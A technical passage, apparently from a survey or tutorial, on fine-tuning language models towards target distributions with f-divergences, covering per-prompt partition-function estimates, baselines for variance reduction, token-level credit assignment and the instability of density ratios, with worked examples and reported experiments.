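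Early in such a run, the estimate can be very poor. GPT-2 produces "amazing" in about one text in a thousand. With β = 0.1, for example, P/π at the start is 1 for a text without the word and about 22,000 for a text with it, so Z is about 23. A first batch of 258 texts, the default batch size in these experiments, has a 0.77 probability of containing no "amazing". In that case the estimate after the batch is 1, about 23 times too small. If exactly one text contains the word, the estimate is about 86, nearly four times too large. The final models can still agree because the running average keeps improving over thousands of batches and, for the two KL divergences, errors in Z do not change the expected direction of the step.

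The experiment uses one target, with no prompts and no zero-probability text. It is good evidence that the running average works when all samples contribute to the same Z, but it does not test estimates based on only a few samples.

### One partition function per prompt

Most language models respond to a prompt, such as an article to summarize or a theorem to prove. Each prompt s has its own unnormalized target Pₛ and partition function Zₛ. For a yes/no test, Zₛ is the base model's pass rate on s, which may be near 1 for an easy theorem and near 0 for a hard one.

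Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, extended DPG to this setting. They minimize the forward KL averaged over prompts. At each iteration they draw 32 prompts and sample M texts for each, with M = 32 for translation and summarization and M = 64 for code. The average of Pₛ(x)/π(x) over the M texts is the estimate of Zₛ, and the weight of each text in the update is

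Pₛ(x)/(π(x)·(Ẑₛ + ε))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

With prompts, the learning rate can't absorb the partition function because Zₛ differs between prompts. Leaving out Zₛ, or using the same constant for every prompt, multiplies each prompt's gradient by a factor proportional to Zₛ. A prompt with a pass rate of 40% then counts a hundred times as much as one with a pass rate of 0.4%. This weighting doesn't change the optimum for a policy that can match every target exactly. An ordinary model can't, so the weighting shifts its optimum towards fitting the prompts on which the base model already did well.

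Korbak and colleagues measured the effect of estimating each Zₛ separately by training a second version with one running constant in place of all the Zₛ. In the translation task, the model had to write English number words as digits in French, which the base model did in 0.6% of cases. Separate estimates raised the rate to about 70% and cut the average distance to the targets by almost half, a much better result than with the constant. In the summarization task, a summary had to name at least four people, places or organizations, all of them mentioned in the article. The version with the constant did worse on every measure, and after about 500 of the 1,000 training epochs it began to move away from the targets again.

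For code the gap was smaller, especially when the test was whether a Python function compiled. Korbak and colleagues explain this by the spread of Zₛ, its standard deviation divided by its mean. The spread was lower for the two code tasks than for summarization, so a constant was a better approximation. The explanation agrees with the formula, but it is based on three tasks that also differ in model and data. The measured spread also presumably includes sampling noise, since the Zₛ have to be estimated.

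### When no sample passes

With a yes/no test and few samples, all the responses to a prompt often fail. Every value of Pₛ(x) is then zero, and so is the estimate of Zₛ. The forward-KL weight would be zero divided by zero, but the ε in the denominator makes it zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the step. This must have happened to most prompts at the start of the translation experiment. If every sentence had a pass rate of 0.6%, all 32 translations of a sentence would fail with probability 0.82. With unequal pass rates averaging 0.6%, the average probability would be higher.

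Skipping these prompts brings back some of the bias that separate estimates are meant to remove. At the start of training π = a, so P/π is 1 for a passing text and 0 for a failing one. Dividing by the estimate gives the average score of the passing texts, if there are any. Since these are samples from the target, their average score has the correct expected value. The expected gradient for prompt s is therefore the correct one multiplied by the probability that at least one of the M texts passes:

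1 − (1 − Zₛ)^M

The next table shows how much a prompt counts, relative to one with Zₛ = 0.4, if ε is negligible.

| Zₛ | One constant for all prompts | Estimate from 4 texts | Estimate from 32 texts | Exact Zₛ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1 |

Estimating Zₛ from 32 texts gives a prompt with a pass rate of 5% most of the weight it should have, but a prompt with a pass rate of 0.6% still gets less than a fifth. With four texts, the estimate is only slightly better than a constant for either prompt. An exact Zₛ would give hard prompts their full weight on average, but the size of the steps would vary widely. At a pass rate of 0.6%, the rare passing text would get a weight of about 167, whereas the estimate from 32 texts usually gives it 32. The estimation error therefore limits the largest weights, but it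 also leaves hard prompts with too little weight.

The imbalance shrinks during training if the policy learns to pass more often. But a prompt whose responses all fail does not contribute to this learning, so the model can improve on it only through what it learns from other prompts.

### Measuring the pass rate in advance

For a yes/no test, a developer can also estimate Zₛ before training by sampling responses from the base model and calculating the fraction that pass. This is the same estimator as before with the base model in place of the policy, since P/a equals b(x). Kruszewski and colleagues compared the two approaches for α-DPG on Lean proofs, computing Zₛ either during training from four sampled responses per theorem or once from 128 responses by the base model. They found no clear advantage for the second approach and used the first in their main experiments.

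The first version also takes less compute. Measuring 128 responses for each of roughly 9,800 training problems requires about 1.25 million proof attempts, about twelve times the 102,400 used in the training run itself (512 per step for 200 steps).

Two things may explain why the better estimate did not help. In the alpha family, misestimating Zₛ by a factor of c only changes the prompt's weight, by a factor of c^(−(1−α)). A tenfold error changes the weight by about 0.2% at α = 0.999 but by a factor of 5.6 at α = 0.25, so the result at large α does not show whether a better estimate would help at small α. The task was also fairly easy for the base model, which proved a test theorem in about 55% of attempts. At that rate, four attempts rarely all fail, although some theorems are much harder than average.

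Even 128 attempts can be too few for a hard theorem. If the base model proves a theorem in 1% of attempts, all 128 attempts fail with probability 0.28. An estimate made before training also doesn't improve during training, whereas an estimate from the policy's samples becomes more precise as the policy approaches the target.

Estimating Zₛ in advance can also reveal that the policy has narrowed too far. Suppose a theorem has Zₛ = 0.2, and the policy now produces only one proof, which has a base-model probability of 0.001. All four samples are then that proof, P/π is 0.001, and the batch estimate of Zₛ is also 0.001. This gives the proof w = 1, as if the policy matched the target. A developer who used Zₛ = 0.2 would instead get w = 0.005, which shows that the policy produces this proof 200 times too often. The same error occurs when a batch misses text C, but here more samples from the policy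 would not reveal it.

Kruszewski and colleagues also set a lower limit of 0.0001 on their estimates of Zₛ, which avoids division by zero when every attempt at a theorem fails. All the attempts then get the same pseudo-reward, and subtracting the baseline, the average over the other attempts, cancels it. The limit also keeps the estimate from becoming arbitrarily small when the policy is narrow. If the single proof in the example had a base-model probability of one in a billion, the limit would give it w = 0.00001 instead of 1.

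### Prompts with graded rewards

For a tilted target, Zₛ is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over responses sampled from the base model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that estimating Zₛ requires only the rewards of sampled responses, but that rare high rewards make the estimate very noisy. Suppose β = 0.1 and one response in 10,000 has a reward of 1 while all the others have a reward of 0. The rare response contributes about 2.2 to Zₛ and the others contribute about 1. A thousand samples miss the rare response with probability 0.90, and when they do, the estimate is 1 instead of 3.2.

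The method in that paper avoids the problem by replacing each response's reward with its quantile, the fraction of the base model's responses to the same prompt that have a lower reward. If ties are rare, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so Zₛ is always β·(exp(1/β) − 1). This changes the target, which now depends on the ranking of responses but not on how much better one is than another. The method also has to estimate each response's quantile from base-model samples, and the formula for Zₛ does not apply to a yes/no reward, where nearly all responses are tied.

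Another shortcut keeps the reward and approximates log Zₛ by the average reward divided by the temperature, which plays the role of β. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies this approximation in a method that repeatedly tilts the current policy towards higher rewards. An average of a few sampled rewards is much less noisy than an average of their exponentials. But the approximation is too low unless all rewards are equal, and the gap grows as the temperature falls. With a 0/1 reward and a pass rate of 10%, log Zₛ is 0.16 at temperature 1, and the approximation gives 0.10. At temperature 0.1, log Zₛ is 7.7 and the approximation gives 1.0. More samples do not reduce this error, and the method minimizes a modified loss.

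A developer can also train a small network to predict Zₛ from the model's internal representation of the prompt, as *FlowRL* (2025) does. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses such predictions to choose prompts of suitable difficulty.

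## Baselines and other ways to reduce variance

Even with an exact Z, the gradient estimate varies from batch to batch. Part of this noise comes from an offset that all the pseudo-rewards share. The offset multiplies random scores and carries no information about the target. Subtracting a baseline removes the offset with almost no extra computation. How much this reduces the variance depends on the divergence and on how close the policy already is to the target.

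### Why the expected gradient stays the same

Let R(x) = −f′(π(x)/p(x)) be the pseudo-reward and B a number that does not depend on the sampled text. Subtracting B from R changes the expected step by −B·E_π[∇log π(x)], and this average is zero:

E_π[∇log π(x)] = Σₓ π(x)·∇log π(x) = Σₓ ∇π(x) = ∇Σₓ π(x) = ∇1 = 0

The expected step therefore stays the same for any B that is independent of the sample whose pseudo-reward it adjusts. B may depend on the prompt, on earlier batches or on the other samples in the batch. The proof also assumes that the samples come from the policy itself; samples from another model require a reweighted baseline.

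Go and colleagues give a second derivation, which changes f instead of the gradient estimate. As noted for the alpha family, adding B·(t − 1) to f leaves the divergence unchanged. This also holds for a filtered target. In that case, the sum of π(x) over the allowed texts is less than one by the policy's probability on the excluded texts. The extra term for excluded texts offsets this shortfall because its slope, f′(∞), also increases by B. The new function's pseudo-reward is R − B, so choosing a baseline amounts to choosing among functions that define the same divergence.

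### The exact baseline for the forward KL

B is usually the average pseudo-reward. For most divergences this average changes as the policy approaches the target. For the reverse KL it is −1 − KL(π‖p), or −1.38 in the three-text example. For the forward KL the pseudo-reward is w, which always averages to 1 because P/π averages to Z.

The forward-KL baseline is fixed at 1, or at Z if the code uses P/π, and the running average already estimates Z. Korbak and colleagues point out that this is an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, where the average reward changes with every update and needs a new estimate each time.

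When the policy reaches the target, w = 1 for every text, so with the baseline every sample contributes exactly zero. Without it, every sample contributes its full score, and the scores cancel only on average. For the policy with one number per text, the variance of a single sample's contribution, summed over the three parameters, is 0.605 without the baseline. A policy trained without a baseline would keep moving at random around the target unless the developer lowered the learning rate or enlarged the batch. If the estimate of Z is 1% too low, the baseline still removes all but about a ten-thousandth of the variance.

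The same reasoning applies to any f that has a derivative at 1, since all pseudo-rewards then equal −f′(1) at the target. For Jensen–Shannon this value is zero, so the noise in the gradient estimate disappears at the target even without a baseline. Total variation is the exception, because its pseudo-reward jumps at w = 1.

A baseline helps the forward KL much less when the policy is far from the target. Let V be the variance of w under the policy. If the length of the score is unrelated to w, the average squared contribution of a sample is proportional to 1 + V without the baseline and to V with it. The baseline therefore removes a fraction 1/(1 + V), which is 36% in the example (the actual reduction is 38%). For a filtered target, if one base-model text in a thousand passes the filter, V is 999 at the start and the baseline removes 0.1%. Once half the policy's texts pass, and their relative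 probabilities match the target's, V is 1 and the baseline removes half. No baseline can remove the noise caused by the spread of w.

With a filtered target, the baseline also changes the pseudo-reward of failing texts from 0 to −1, so even a batch in which every text fails moves the policy. The direction is right on average because the scores average to zero over all texts, which means that pushing down the failing texts pushes up the passing ones. But at a pass rate of one in a thousand, the expected step from such a batch is only about a thousandth of the exact gradient, and the rest of the step is noise.

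### Estimating the baseline

For the other three divergences, Go and colleagues used an exponential moving average of the pseudo-rewards as the baseline, with weight 0.99. Each update keeps 99% of the old value and takes 1% from the new pseudo-rewards, so the influence of a batch halves after about 69 updates. The average lags when the pseudo-rewards change quickly, which makes the baseline less effective. The lag does not bias the gradient as long as the current batch enters the average only after its own step.

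The average over the current batch does not lag. However, it includes the sample whose pseudo-reward it adjusts, which violates the second condition of the proof. Write Rᵢ and sᵢ for the pseudo-reward and score of sample i, R̄ for the batch average and G for the expected value of R·s. With n independent samples,

E[(1/n)·Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)·sᵢ] = G − (1/n²)·Σᵢ Σⱼ E[Rⱼ·sᵢ]

For j ≠ i the samples are independent, so E[Rⱼ·sᵢ] = E[Rⱼ]·E[sᵢ] = 0. The n terms with j = i each equal G, so the expected estimate is G·(n − 1)/n. The expected step keeps its direction but shrinks by half with two samples, by a quarter with four and by 0.4% with 258.

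The leave-one-out mean avoids this by averaging only the other n − 1 samples. Since

Rᵢ − (leave-one-out mean) = (Rᵢ − R̄)·n/(n − 1)

it gives the same step as the batch mean, multiplied by n/(n − 1). Suppose a batch contains one A and one C, with forward-KL pseudo-rewards 0.5 and 5. The batch mean turns them into −2.25 and 2.25, the leave-one-out mean into −4.5 and 4.5. If n never changes, the learning rate can absorb the difference. Kruszewski and colleagues used the leave-one-out mean for their Lean proofs.

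Neither of these means is the constant that minimizes the variance. The expected gradient does not depend on B, so minimizing the variance means minimizing E_π[(R − B)²·‖s‖²], where ‖s‖² is the squared length of the score. This is a quadratic function of B. Setting its derivative to zero gives

B* = E_π[R·‖s‖²]/E_π[‖s‖²]

The optimal baseline B* is an average of the pseudo-rewards R, weighted by the squared length of each text's score, ‖s‖². It equals the plain average if R and ‖s‖² are uncorrelated. Korbak and colleagues credit Weaver and Tao (2001) with the general proof, and Dayan (1990), who studied a choice between two actions, with first observing that the plain average is not optimal. In the example, B* for the forward KL is 1.93, while the plain average is 1, because text C has both the largest w and the longest score.

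The next table shows the variance of the forward-KL gradient estimate in the example, summed over the three parameters, for batches of n samples.

| Baseline | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 1.50 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Exact average (1) | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Variance-minimizing (1.93) | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

With two samples, the leave-one-out mean is a single pseudo-reward, and its noise cancels most of the benefit, but with ten samples it is almost as good as the exact value. B* is better still, but practitioners rarely use it because it requires the norm of each sample's score, and training code normally computes only the sum of the gradients over the batch.

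Many reinforcement-learning implementations also divide the centred rewards by their standard deviation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models on mathematics, samples several responses per prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Unlike the subtraction, the division changes the objective. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a pass/fail reward and large groups, the expected gradient equals the gradient of 2·arcsin(√z), where z is the policy's pass rate on the prompt. The division multiplies the prompt's gradient by 1/√(z(1 − z)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. With a single target and no prompts, dividing by a fixed number would only rescale the step.

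### Experiments with and without a baseline

Korbak and colleagues added the exact forward-KL baseline to DPG and compared the two versions on ten tasks, with GPT-2 small as the base model. In six tasks, every text had to contain a given word, contain a word from a list, or have positive or negative sentiment according to a classifier, depending on the task. The other four set percentages for some features of biographies, for instance that half mention a woman. Each run lasted 4,500 epochs, with batches of 512 texts of 40 tokens each. The texts came from an earlier copy of the policy, with the baseline reweighted accordingly. The table shows the estimated forward KL to the target for the base model and the trained policies.

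| Task | Base model | No baseline | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word "amazing" | 6.02 | 2.57 | 2.10 |
| Word "WikiLeaks" | 8.54 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| Science word list | 2.79 | 2.27 | 1.78 |
| Politics word list | 2.65 | 2.70 | 2.01 |
| Positive sentiment | 2.06 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Negative sentiment | 2.14 | 1.72 | 1.66 |
| 50% women | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Four topics, 25% each | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
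| 50% women, all sports | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| 50% women, all science | 0.00 | 1.52 | 1.41 |

The baseline reduced the final divergence in nine of the ten tasks and increased it in the sports task, although the paper's caption reports a reduction in all ten. With the baseline, the policy also met the requirements more often in seven tasks and stayed closer to the base model in all ten.

Some of the estimates are clearly wrong. The base model cannot be at distance zero from the science target, since it rarely meets the requirements. The reversal in the sports task and some of the gains might therefore be estimation errors. The paper gives no error bars for these comparisons, although it describes the variation between random seeds as negligible. The difference for positive sentiment is too small to be meaningful.

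The baseline gave the largest relative improvements on the tasks for 50% women and for four topics, where it roughly halved the divergence. The base model starts close to these targets, which is where the formula 1/(1 + V) predicts the most benefit. On both tasks, the policy trained without a baseline ended further from the target than the base model was, by the same estimates.

The effect was clearest with small batches. Korbak and colleagues repeated the "amazing" and four-topic tasks with batches of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 texts. With the baseline and batches of 256, it took one million samples for half of the policy's texts to contain "amazing". With batches of 2,048, it took four million samples but only about half as many steps. Without the baseline, the policy trained on batches of 256 never reached half.

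They also measured gradient variance directly on two tasks, with three seeds each, and found it lower with the baseline in both. The centred pseudo-rewards also give a measure of progress, because their average absolute value under the policy, E_π|w − 1|, is twice the total variation distance to the target. In the example this average is 0.8, so the distance is 0.40.

Go and colleagues tested baselines for all four of their divergences, using the tilted target that rewards the word "amazing". The baseline helped every divergence, especially the reverse KL. They attribute the reverse KL's larger gain to its large negative pseudo-rewards.

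A calculation for the start of training supports their explanation. In the earlier example with β = 0.1 and Z ≈ 23, a text without the word has w = 0.043 and a reverse-KL pseudo-reward of −4.1, while a text with the word has w = 957 and a pseudo-reward of 5.9. Texts with the word are rare, so nearly every sample has the same large negative pseudo-reward, and subtracting the average reduces the mean square from about 17 to 0.1. For the forward KL, the mean square is about 915, almost all from the rare texts with the word, and subtracting 1 lowers it by only 0.1%.

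Part of the baseline's benefit in both papers may come from the use of Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient estimates. When a baseline removes noise, these estimates become smaller, so Adam takes longer steps in the useful direction.

A larger batch also reduces the noise, including the part that no baseline can remove, but halving the variance takes twice as many samples. Go and colleagues found that batches of 2,048 made forward-KL training less noisy, though it still did worse than the other divergences.

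### Credit for individual tokens

The estimates so far give every token in a text the same coefficient, computed from the whole text. But a token can't influence the tokens before it, and for the reverse KL this makes it possible to reduce the variance further.

The score of a text is the sum of its token scores, sₜ = ∇log π(xₜ | x₍<t₎), where x₍<t₎ denotes the tokens before position t. The next-token probabilities also sum to one, so the proof above applies at every position and shows that sₜ averages to zero given x₍<t₎. We can therefore add any term that depends only on x₍<t₎ to the coefficient of sₜ without changing the expected gradient.

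For the reverse KL to a tilted target, the coefficient is, up to a constant,

r(x)/β − Σⱼ log(π(xⱼ | x₍<j₎)/a(xⱼ | x₍<j₎))

The earlier tokens determine the terms with j < t, so an implementation can leave them out of the coefficient of sₜ. It has to keep the terms with j ≥ t, because xₜ affects which tokens follow. It also has to keep the whole reward, which depends on the complete text. If the log-ratios at different positions were independent and equally variable, dropping the past terms would remove nearly half of the variance that the penalty adds to the coefficients.

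This works because the logarithm turns a product of token ratios into a sum. Suppose that the tokens before position t contribute a factor of 4 to w and the remaining tokens a factor of 0.5. For the reverse KL, log w = log 4 + log 0.5, and we can drop log 4. For the forward KL, the coefficient is 4·0.5 = 2. Removing the factor of 4 would reduce the contribution of the token at position t to a quarter of its correct size, and training would no longer follow the gradient of the forward KL. The pseudo-rewards of Jensen–Shannon, total variation and the alpha divergences other than the two KLs do not split into a sum of past and future terms either.

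For any divergence, the baseline can still depend on the earlier tokens. For the forward KL, the average of w over all continuations of an opening is p(x₍<t₎)/π(x₍<t₎), the density ratio of the opening. This would be the natural replacement for the constant 1, but computing p(x₍<t₎) requires a sum over every continuation. Korbak and colleagues suggest a learned value function as a next step, which here would be a network that predicts the average pseudo-reward from the opening.

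### When the reference is normalized at every token

The problem does not arise if the distribution to match is an ordinary language model. Such a model gives a probability for every next token, so the density ratio is known at each position and there is no Z to estimate. Yao and colleagues study this case, in which a policy is trained for reward while a penalty keeps it near a reference model π_ref. Let wᵢ = π_ref(xᵢ | x₍<i₎)/π(xᵢ | x₍<i₎) be the ratio at token i, and g a differentiable convex function. Their penalty is β times the expected sum of g(wᵢ) over the tokens of a text, and its contribution to the coefficient of token i's score is

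−β·(Σ_{j≥i} g(wⱼ) − wᵢ·g′(wᵢ))

The sum comes from the effect of token i on itself and later tokens, and the second term comes from differentiating g(wᵢ) directly. The terms for earlier tokens drop out for every g because the penalty is defined as a sum over tokens.

This penalty generally differs from an f-divergence between whole texts, though the two agree for the reverse KL, where g(w) = −log w. For the forward KL, the penalty compares next-token probabilities after openings sampled from the policy, while the divergence between whole texts compares them after openings sampled from the reference. The method also does not apply directly to a filtered or tilted target, because the target's next-token probabilities are unknown.

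GRPO implementations usually omit the future terms, which is the token-by-token mistake that Tang and Munos describe. Yao and colleagues added these terms for the reverse KL by keeping a running sum of log-ratios from the end of each response and subtracting the result from GRPO's normalized reward. They trained three Qwen3 models on about 12,000 mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, did better with the future terms on all six benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 63.9%, compared with 51.3% with the usual penalty and 53.1% with no penalty. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse with the future terms than with the usual penalty on four of the six benchmarks, and results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model were mixed.

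These experiments test the effect of restoring missing future terms. They don't show how much dropping the past terms from a correct gradient reduces noise. Training collapsed for all three models in a version that subtracted the penalty for the whole text from the reward before normalization, but that version also changed the group's average and standard deviation.

Yao and colleagues also tried a baseline for the less noisy KL estimate that Tang and Munos analysed, computed here at each token. This estimate is never negative, so its future sum always lowers the coefficient, most of all for early tokens. Their baseline was the average estimate per token in the batch, multiplied by the number of tokens left in the response. For the reverse KL, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse with this baseline on five of six benchmarks, falling from 84.8% to 68.3% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition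 problems. Yao and colleagues suspect that the baseline was too coarse.

Another possible cause is that the unbiasedness proof requires a baseline independent of the sample, and this one is not, because the number of tokens left depends on the current token and those after it. Apart from the small effect of including each response in the batch average, the baseline changes the expected step by β times the average estimate times the gradient of the expected response length, which in effect rewards longer responses.

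## Why density ratios are unstable and how training copes

Subtracting a baseline does not remove the noise caused by the spread of the density ratio w. This spread depends on how far the policy is from the target and can grow exponentially with text length. Several remedies make the gradient estimate less noisy, but most also weaken the signal or change the objective.

### The variance of w is a divergence

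Since w averages to 1 under the policy, its variance is

Var_π(w) = E_π[w²] − 1 = Σₓ p(x)²/π(x) − 1 = χ²(p‖π)

The last expression is the chi-squared divergence of the target from the policy. It is itself an f-divergence, with f(t) = 1/t − 1. In the three-text example it is

0.7·0.5² + 0.2·0.75² + 0.1·5² − 1 = 1.79

Text C contributes 2.5 of the 2.79 before the subtraction, so nearly all of the spread comes from the text that the policy produces least often.

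For a large batch, the effective sample size is the batch size divided by 1 + χ². In the example, 1 + χ² is 2.79, so the effective sample size is about 36% of the batch, matching the 3.6 effective samples out of ten found earlier. For a filtered target at the start of training, w is 1/Z for passing texts and 0 for the rest. Then 1 + χ² = 1/Z, so the effective share of the batch is the pass rate, Z.

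### Growth with length

The target also has next-token probabilities, although nobody can compute them, so a text's ratio w is a product of one ratio per token. If the ratios at different positions are independent, 1 + χ² is also a product of one factor per token. Suppose each factor is 1.05. For texts of 40 tokens, the product is 1.05⁴⁰ ≈ 7, so a batch of 258 texts is equivalent to about 37 samples from the target. For 500 tokens, it is about 4×10¹⁰, and no feasible batch is equivalent to even one sample.

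Such growth requires small differences at many positions. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a counterexample with random paths across an n-by-n grid that move only up or right. The target makes all paths equally likely, while the proposal flips a fair coin at each step until the path reaches an edge. The two distributions differ mainly near the end of the path, and the number of samples needed grows only like √n.

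At the start of training, a target that requires a particular word resembles the grid example, because the spread of w depends only on the pass rate. But training changes the policy's probabilities at every position, and small deviations from the target can then multiply over the length of the text.

### How many samples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that importance weighting needs about exp(KL(p‖π)) samples from the policy. More precisely, if log w usually stays within s of its mean for texts drawn from the target, then exp(KL + O(s)) samples are sufficient and exp(KL − O(s)) are necessary, where O(s) is a modest multiple of s. The forward KL, which DPG minimizes, is therefore also roughly the logarithm of the number of samples DPG needs.

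In a text version of one of their examples, the policy chooses 100 binary tokens by fair coin flips, and the target sets each token to 1 with probability 0.7. The forward KL is 8.2, so the threshold is about 3,700 samples. A criterion based on the variance of w would require 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million. Doubling the text's length squares both sample sizes.

The two criteria differ because the variance averages w², which a few enormous ratios dominate. As *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains, the KL averages log w, which dampens them. exp(KL) is at most 1 + χ², and the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. For the 500-token text above, log w is approximately normal if it is the sum of many small independent contributions. Its variance is then log(4×10¹⁰) ≈ 24.4, and the forward KL is half of that, 12.2. This puts the threshold at about 200,000 samples instead of 4×10¹⁰. The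 threshold is only a rough guide, because the standard deviation of log w is about 4.9 and a shift of one standard deviation changes the threshold by a factor of about 140.

For a filtered target at the start of training, both criteria give 1/Z. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derived necessary sample sizes from several f-divergences and found that the KL and chi-squared divergences give sharper bounds than total variation or the Hellinger distance. For example, the filtered target's total variation distance from the base model is 1 − Z, which rises only from 0.999 to 0.999999 when the pass rate falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, while 1/Z grows by a factor of 1,000.

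The proof also shows that below the threshold, the estimate of Z is probably too low, as in the batches that contain no C. A self-normalized estimate, which divides by the sum of the weights in the batch, fails less visibly. With a hundredth of the samples needed, it has a probability of at least 0.9 of assigning all of the target's probability to texts whose w is well below what is typical for the target, even though those texts may hold only a small part of that probability.

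Above the threshold, the error bound shrinks slowly because one of its terms falls with the fourth root of the sample size. Reducing that term to 0.1 requires 10,000 times as many samples as the threshold. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that their bounds may not be tight. For the related problem of estimating the probability of a rare event, *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a single necessary and sufficient condition.

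### Effective sample size as a warning sign

The true divergence is unknown during training, so developers often monitor the effective sample size of the current batch, which can be computed without Z because a constant factor in the weights cancels. A low value reliably indicates that a few texts dominate the estimate, but a high value can mean either that the policy is close to the target or that the batch missed texts that are likely under the target. For instance, a batch of eight A's and two B's has an effective sample size of 9.7 out of 10, although it contains nothing from half of the target.

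Chatterjee and Diaconis proved a similar result for the estimated variance of an importance-weighted average. For any tolerance, the estimated variance very probably falls below it by some sample size that does not depend on the two distributions. In their simulation of the coin-flip example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a run of a million samples, even while the actual error was large. They could not prove the same for self-normalized diagnostics such as the effective sample size, but they suspect similar problems.

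A different proposed check averages the largest weight's share of the total weight over many batches of the same size. A batch size passes the check if this average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the coin-flip example, the check correctly showed that small batches were inadequate.

They also constructed a case in which this check fails, and it fails too for a tilted target that favors a rare word. GPT-2 produces the word "Wikileaks" in 8 texts out of a million. With a yes/no reward for the word and β = 0.05, texts containing it make up 99.97% of the target. But 99.8% of batches of 258 contain no such text, so all their weights are equal. The largest weight's share averages about 0.006, which passes the check.

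### A word that occurs eight times in a million

With a filtered target for the same word, a text that contains it has w = 1/(8×10⁻⁶) = 125,000 at the start of training. Go and colleagues used batches of 258 texts for this task, so one such text appears about every 480 batches. Under the forward KL without a baseline, only a batch that contains such a text produces a step, and that step is about 480 times as long as the average over all batches.

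The table compares the pseudo-rewards for this target. The reverse KL is missing because it is infinite.

| Divergence | With the word | Without the word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 125,000 | 0 | 125,000 |
| α = 0.5 | 705 | −2 | 707 |
| α = 0.9 | 22.3 | −10 | 32.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 11.0 | −0.7 | 11.7 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The forward KL has by far the most noise at this point, but its signal is larger by the same factor. Let z be the pass rate and D the difference in the last column. Once the exact average is subtracted, a passing text has pseudo-reward (1 − z)·D and a failing text has −z·D. On any batch, the five divergences therefore produce the same step, scaled by D. A batch with no passing texts is no more informative under one divergence than under another, and a suitably lower learning rate would make the forward KL behave exactly like total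 variation.

Once training has changed the policy, the scale of D differs between the divergences. When half of the policy's texts contain the word, with the right relative probabilities among those texts, D is 2 for the forward KL, 1.1 for Jensen–Shannon and still 1 for total variation. A learning rate that suits the forward KL at the end of training is therefore far too high at the start.

Go and colleagues used Adam, which prevents the largest jumps in the parameters. With Adam's usual settings, however, a single gradient spike keeps later steps small for a thousand batches or more.

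Second, passing texts no longer have the same w. Suppose the policy has become 100 times more likely to write one kind of sentence with "Wikileaks" and no more likely to write another. Then w is 1,250 for the first kind and 125,000 for the second. The forward KL gives the second kind 100 times the pseudo-reward of the first, while Jensen–Shannon gives the first 6.4 and the second 11.0. Rescaling can't remove the 100-fold difference, so the forward-KL estimate depends on a few rare texts.

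### How each pseudo-reward fails

The forward KL estimate becomes unstable where w is large, which happens for texts that the policy produces much too rarely. The estimate is unbiased, but most batches miss these texts, and the occasional batch that contains one gives a value that is much too large.

The reverse KL has the opposite problem, because log w falls without limit as w approaches zero. In Go and colleagues' sentiment task, the target's factor φ(x)¹⁰ adds 10·log φ(x) to the pseudo-reward. This term is −1.1 for a text the classifier rates 0.9 and −46 for one rated 0.01. Go and colleagues link such values to a burst of noise early in training and to the policy's later concentration on part of the target.

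Even so, length is much less of a problem for the reverse KL. In the 500-token example, the standard deviation of log w is 4.9, while that of w is about 200,000. With independent tokens, the variance of log w grows in proportion to length, while the variance of w grows exponentially. The drawback is that the policy never samples the parts of the target it no longer covers, and even if it did, a text with w = 125,000 would get a pseudo-reward of only about 11.

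Jensen–Shannon avoids both extremes, but its pseudo-reward is nearly flat when w is small. In the 500-token example, a typical text from the policy has w ≈ 5×10⁻⁶, and only about 0.7% of samples have w > 1. The typical text and one with a ratio ten times as high both get a pseudo-reward of almost exactly −log 2. Under the reverse KL, their pseudo-rewards would differ by log 10 ≈ 2.3.

Total variation fails close to the target because its pseudo-reward jumps between −0.5 and 0.5 however small the remaining error is. Suppose the policy in the three-text example has reached probabilities of 0.352, 0.149 and 0.499, which is a total variation distance of 0.002 from the target. One exact gradient step with learning rate 1 lowers the probability of A to 0.27 and increases the distance to 0.08. The same step for the forward KL reduces the distance to 0.0013. Training with total variation can settle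 only if the developer lowers the learning rate along the way, and the sampling noise also stays large until then.

### Capping the ratio

A simple remedy is to replace w by min(w, c) for some cap c. This cap applies to target over policy, unlike the better-known clipping in reinforcement learning, which limits the ratio between a new and an old policy. Statisticians usually describe such truncation as trading variance for bias. In this case the bias has a precise interpretation, because the capped pseudo-reward belongs to another f-divergence:

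f(t) = −log t for t ≥ 1/c, and f(t) = log c + 1 − c·t for t < 1/c

The function is the forward KL's −log t with its steep end replaced by a straight line. If c > 1, the divergence is still zero only at the target, so a well-specified policy has the same optimum as under the forward KL.

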